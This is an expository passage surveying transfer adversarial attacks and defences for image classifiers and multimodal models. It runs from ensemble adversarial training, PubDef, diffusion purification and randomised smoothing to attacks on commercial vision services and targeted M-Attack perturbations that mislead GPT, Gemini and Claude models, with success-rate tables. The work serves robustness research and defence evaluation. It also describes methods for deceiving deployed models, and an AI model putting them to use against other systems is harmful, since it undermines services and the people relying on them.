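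Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound for this method from the theory of domain adaptation, which covers models used on data that differs from their training data. If the network resists the attacks used in training, the bound limits its error against a future attacker who is not "much stronger" on average. The defender cannot check that condition in advance.

They tested the networks with 20 transferred attacks, made on networks that had played no part in the training. These are the error rates on ordinary images and under the most successful of those attacks:

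| Training | Inception v3, ordinary images | Inception v3, attacked | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary images | Inception-ResNet v2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| One-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 40.8% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 24.2% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 27.0% |

For the last Inception-ResNet v2, the best attack added only about seven percentage points to the ordinary error rate. Iterative attacks with full access to these networks still broke them, but at the time they rarely transferred from one model to another.

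The same network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of the NIPS 2017 contest, with an accuracy of 95.3% under attack and 97.9% on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so later attackers had full access to it. The eventual winning defence also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. A team that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published network had the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%.

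### How momentum and ensembles weakened the defence

The 20 test attacks included FGSM, I-FGSM and similar methods, but none with momentum. Dong and colleagues filled that gap. They took four ordinary networks and three that had gone through ensemble adversarial training, held out each of the three in turn, and attacked the other six together. They averaged the logits with equal weights and allowed 20 steps and a limit of 16. These are the success rates on the held-out networks:

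| Held-out target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, trained with two fixed networks | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, trained with three fixed networks | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

Both iterative attacks used the same six surrogates, so the difference between them comes from momentum. Some of that difference may reflect the choice of 20 steps, since I-FGSM transfers worse with more steps.

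The choice of surrogates is a larger concern, because each ensemble contained the two other defended networks. The two defended versions of Inception v3 share an architecture and were trained with two of the same fixed networks, so the attacker had access to networks closely related to the target. With one ordinary surrogate, MI-FGSM had fooled the defended Inception-ResNet v2 at most 15.7% of the time. Defenders would probably have fared better than the table suggests if no networks closely related to theirs were public.

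Even with this help, the attacks failed 60% to 77% of the time against the defended networks. These networks were no longer nearly immune, but three surrogates had been enough to fool ordinary held-out networks 70% to 88% of the time. The defence did worse when Dong and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value, which lets some values change by more than 16. The momentum attack then succeeded 56.4% to 66.5% of the time against the defended networks, which had trained only on examples with a per-pixel limit.

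### Defending only against public models

Adversarial training now usually uses a multi-step attack such as PGD for the inner maximisation, which makes masking harder. But it takes far more computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that these drawbacks are too great to accept for protection against attackers with full access, who are rare in practice. They assume that the defender keeps the parameters secret and stops query attacks by other means, such as monitoring, which leaves attacks crafted on public models.

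Their attacker may use any public model and any known attack algorithm, but can't train a model. The 24 models and 11 algorithms give 264 possible attacks, and choosing among them is treated as a game against the defender. In a small version with four surrogates, the defender trained four networks, one against each surrogate, and picked between them at random. This gave 73.0% accuracy under optimal play. A single network trained against all four surrogates at once was at least 90.4% accurate against each. No efficient method is known for finding the equilibrium of this larger game, so the defence is a practical approximation.

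PubDef takes all its adversarial examples from fixed public models, so the defender can compute them once in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues choose one source model for each kind of training: ordinary, adversarial with a per-pixel limit, adversarial with an L2 limit, and training for resistance to blur and similar corruption. On ImageNet they used only three, because public models of the L2 kind were hard to find. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet:

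| Defence | Ordinary images | Most successful of the 264 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best published adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The undefended network's 0.0% accuracy is far lower than in most transfer experiments. The attacker here gets the best of 264 attempts, and one of the public models may closely resemble the target. The most damaging attack against PubDef also came from a public ResNet-50, and it combined a Nesterov look-ahead, Admix, the blur from TIM and the random resizing from DIM.

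PubDef was trained only on PGD examples from three networks, without any of these tricks. Its accuracy was still only 7.6 points lower against unfamiliar attacks than against those it had trained on. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred examples occupy a small set of directions, so that attacks based on different ideas produce similar perturbations. They also found that ensembles of four public models did no better than the best single surrogate, but they did not test newer ensemble methods.

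PubDef offers little protection against attacks outside its assumptions. PGD with full access to the model reduced its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for standard adversarial training. Adding random noise to every input raised PubDef's accuracy under the query attack to 79.8%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues also concede that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past the defence. PubDef therefore doesn't promise protection against attackers who build their own surrogates, even from 20 images.

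### Cleaning the image first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation from the image. DiffPure, one of the defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures back into natural ones. It first mixes the image with random noise η:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\; x^* + \sqrt{1-a}\; \eta$$

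The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9. A change of 16 levels shrinks to about 0.12, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, enough to hide the change at any single pixel. The broad shapes of the object survive because they extend over many pixels, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail. An adversarial pattern that extends over many pixels may survive too. More noise would remove more of it, but would also erase details that the classifier needs.

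In the benchmark, MI-FGSM fooled DiffPure 13.3% of the time, while GRA, which combines gradients from many nearby images, reached 41.3%. Neither attack included a purifier in its surrogate. An attacker can add one, as the experiments in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* did, so these rates don't measure how well purification works against an attacker who expects it.

### A guarantee for the defender

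The defences so far are supported only by tests, so a better attack may defeat them. Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's prediction for a given image. The proof holds against every attacker, including one with full access to the model.

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that strong formal guarantees for tasks the size of ImageNet appeared out of reach. Randomised smoothing has since made weaker ones possible. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, it can't change within an L2 distance of

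$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with complete certainty. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

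In the formula, a larger σ extends the radius, but the classifier then has to recognise objects through heavier noise and makes more mistakes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the bound in 2019, reported that their ImageNet classifier was both correct and certified for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. By comparison, the undefended ResNet-50 in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests classified 80.4% of ordinary images correctly.

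A radius of 0.5 is also very small compared with the perturbations used in transfer attacks. Changing all 150,528 pixel values by the usual limit of 16 levels gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 24. A perturbation with a norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about a third of one level. The certificate therefore doesn't cover attacks that change every value by the full 16 levels, although the smoothed classifier may still resist some of them.

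Defenders can obtain such a proof because they have the model and can measure p, which an attacker without queries can't do.

### Commercial image services in 2022

A commercial image service may have an unknown architecture, private training data and thousands of labels. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four such services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They trained small surrogate models on ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images per class, and combined different surrogates and attack algorithms into 180 settings. They applied each setting to the same 200 images. They also ran a second experiment of the same kind on gender classification from faces.

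Scoring the replies was difficult because a service may return "sport", "sphere" and "baseball" for the same picture, each with its own confidence. Mao and colleagues listed by hand which labels counted as correct for each class and ignored any returned labels with low confidence. They counted an attack as successful if no correct label remained. This count includes pictures that the service would have mislabelled without the attack.

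The first column below gives the average misclassification rate for attacks made on ResNet surrogates. For the second, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down at random by 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, without using gradients. They tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate.

| Service | Average over the attacks | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
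| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The random patterns did better than the average attack on all four services, so many of the services' errors may have had little to do with weaknesses they shared with the surrogates. Mao and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.8 between misclassification and the L2 norm of the perturbation, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change to any pixel value. This supports the suspicion that some of the apparent progress in transfer attacks comes from changing the image more.

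Several laboratory findings didn't carry over:

- Earlier work had recommended simple surrogates. For recognising objects, ResNets of three depths did equally well, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks.
- VGG surrogates had seemed to transfer best, but no architecture stood out against the services.
- A wide gap between the surrogate's top two logits had seemed to help. On the services, the gap between the top two probabilities was a better guide.

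One finding did hold, because one-step attacks again transferred better than iterative ones. FGSM's misclassification rate was about seven points higher than PGD's.

Mao and colleagues also reported that targeted attacks, which supposedly almost never transfer, succeeded 3% to 10% of the time on average. Their definition of success was lenient, though, because the target was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, and the correct label could still appear in the service's reply.

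None of the nine algorithms they tested used momentum, random resizing or several surrogates at once. The averages therefore describe an unsophisticated attacker and the services as they were in 2022. An earlier attack by Li and colleagues cut a celebrity-recognition service's accuracy to 15.40%, showing that a narrower system could be much easier to fool.

### Multimodal models in 2025

Commercial models such as GPT-4o describe images in words and have no fixed list of labels, so researchers test whether an altered photograph makes the model describe a different picture the attacker chose. This is a targeted attack, the kind that transferred worst between ImageNet classifiers.

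The surrogates are public vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that lies close to the embeddings of matching captions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The method alters photographs so that three CLIP encoders give random crops of them embeddings close to those of the chosen picture. The main test used 100 images from the NIPS 2017 contest, a perturbation limit of 16 and 300 steps.

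The commercial model described both the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as success. A second measure was how many keywords for the chosen picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", appeared in the description of the altered photograph.

| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All |
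|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The reported success rate depends heavily on the threshold for counting a success. The attack usually made GPT-4o mention something from the chosen picture, but only 13% of the descriptions contained every keyword. The 29% rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was measured on 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine points either way.

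The low threshold alone doesn't explain the high rates, because four earlier attacks mostly failed under the same criterion. Three of them, including SSA-CWA, a version of the common-weakness attack, reached at most 9% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The fourth, AnyAttack, reached 23% to 48%. When these attacks failed, the models sometimes described the picture as blurry or abstract, so the perturbation had some effect without producing the intended description.

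M-Attack became much weaker at lower limits. At a limit of 8, it succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o but only 5% on Claude 3.5. At a limit of 4, the rates were 26% and 1%.

In the M-Attack experiments, matching whole images instead of crops gave the closest match on the surrogates but the worst transfer. Using one encoder instead of three also made the attack much weaker. M-Attack uses plain I-FGSM steps without momentum, so its success comes mainly from the crops and the ensemble. Success rates against reasoning models were similar to or higher than those against their ordinary counterparts, perhaps because both kinds process images with similar components.

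### Newer models in 2026

Most of the same team returned to the problem in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper first appeared in February, and a later revision covers models released since. It attributes M-Attack's weakness to unstable gradients. A vision transformer divides an image into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop slightly changes what every patch contains. Gradients from consecutive crops were almost perpendicular, even when the crops overlapped heavily.

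M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K crops at every step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean, the variance of the average is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten unrelated crops, the variance falls to a tenth of the original. With the same ten crops and ρ = 0.1, it falls to 19%, and no number of crops brings it below 10%. The bound covers only how steady the gradient is on the surrogates, not the target, so it has the same gap as the convergence proofs for momentum attacks. The new version also adds momentum, pictures similar to the chosen one, and a more varied set of encoders.

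| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 60% | 61% |

Averaging ten crops takes ten times as many gradients per step as using one, so part of the improvement may come from extra computation.

The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on the two newer OpenAI models, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from two papers that may have used different images or settings, so the exact changes are uncertain. Still, the opposite trends suggest that newer models don't necessarily resist these attacks better. Mao and colleagues had likewise found that more accurate image services weren't necessarily more robust.

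Both sets of results come from one laboratory, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and depend on its choice of pictures, prompts and scoring. They are good evidence that images altered using public encoders can mislead current commercial models, but weaker evidence for the ranking of the companies.

### Do these attackers really send no queries?

M-Attack creates each image without querying the commercial model. However, Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.75 for Claude 3.5 and 1 for the other models, which suggests that they compared results on Claude before choosing its setting. An attacker without queries couldn't do that, so the 29% figure is a slightly optimistic estimate for such an attacker, though the effect may be small.

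When testing a defence, Sitawarin and colleagues report the most successful of 264 attacks, reasoning that an attacker with a few queries could identify a good surrogate. This is sensibly cautious, but an attacker without queries would have to choose one of the 264 blindly and would usually do worse.

Repeated submissions also make it harder to say whether an attack uses queries. If an attack works 29% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 82% of the time. Attempts on the same photograph would probably fail together more often than independent ones, so the real figure should be lower. Sending all five without looking at the replies still involves no queries, but if the attacker uses each reply to choose the next image, the earlier submissions are queries.

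Whether an attacker can do this depends on the system. Sitawarin and colleagues consider settings such as authentication, where one failed attempt may expose the attacker. But anyone with an account can show a public multimodal model a picture and read its description. If a company uses such a model inside a private system, an attacker who knows which model it is can test the attack on the public version first.
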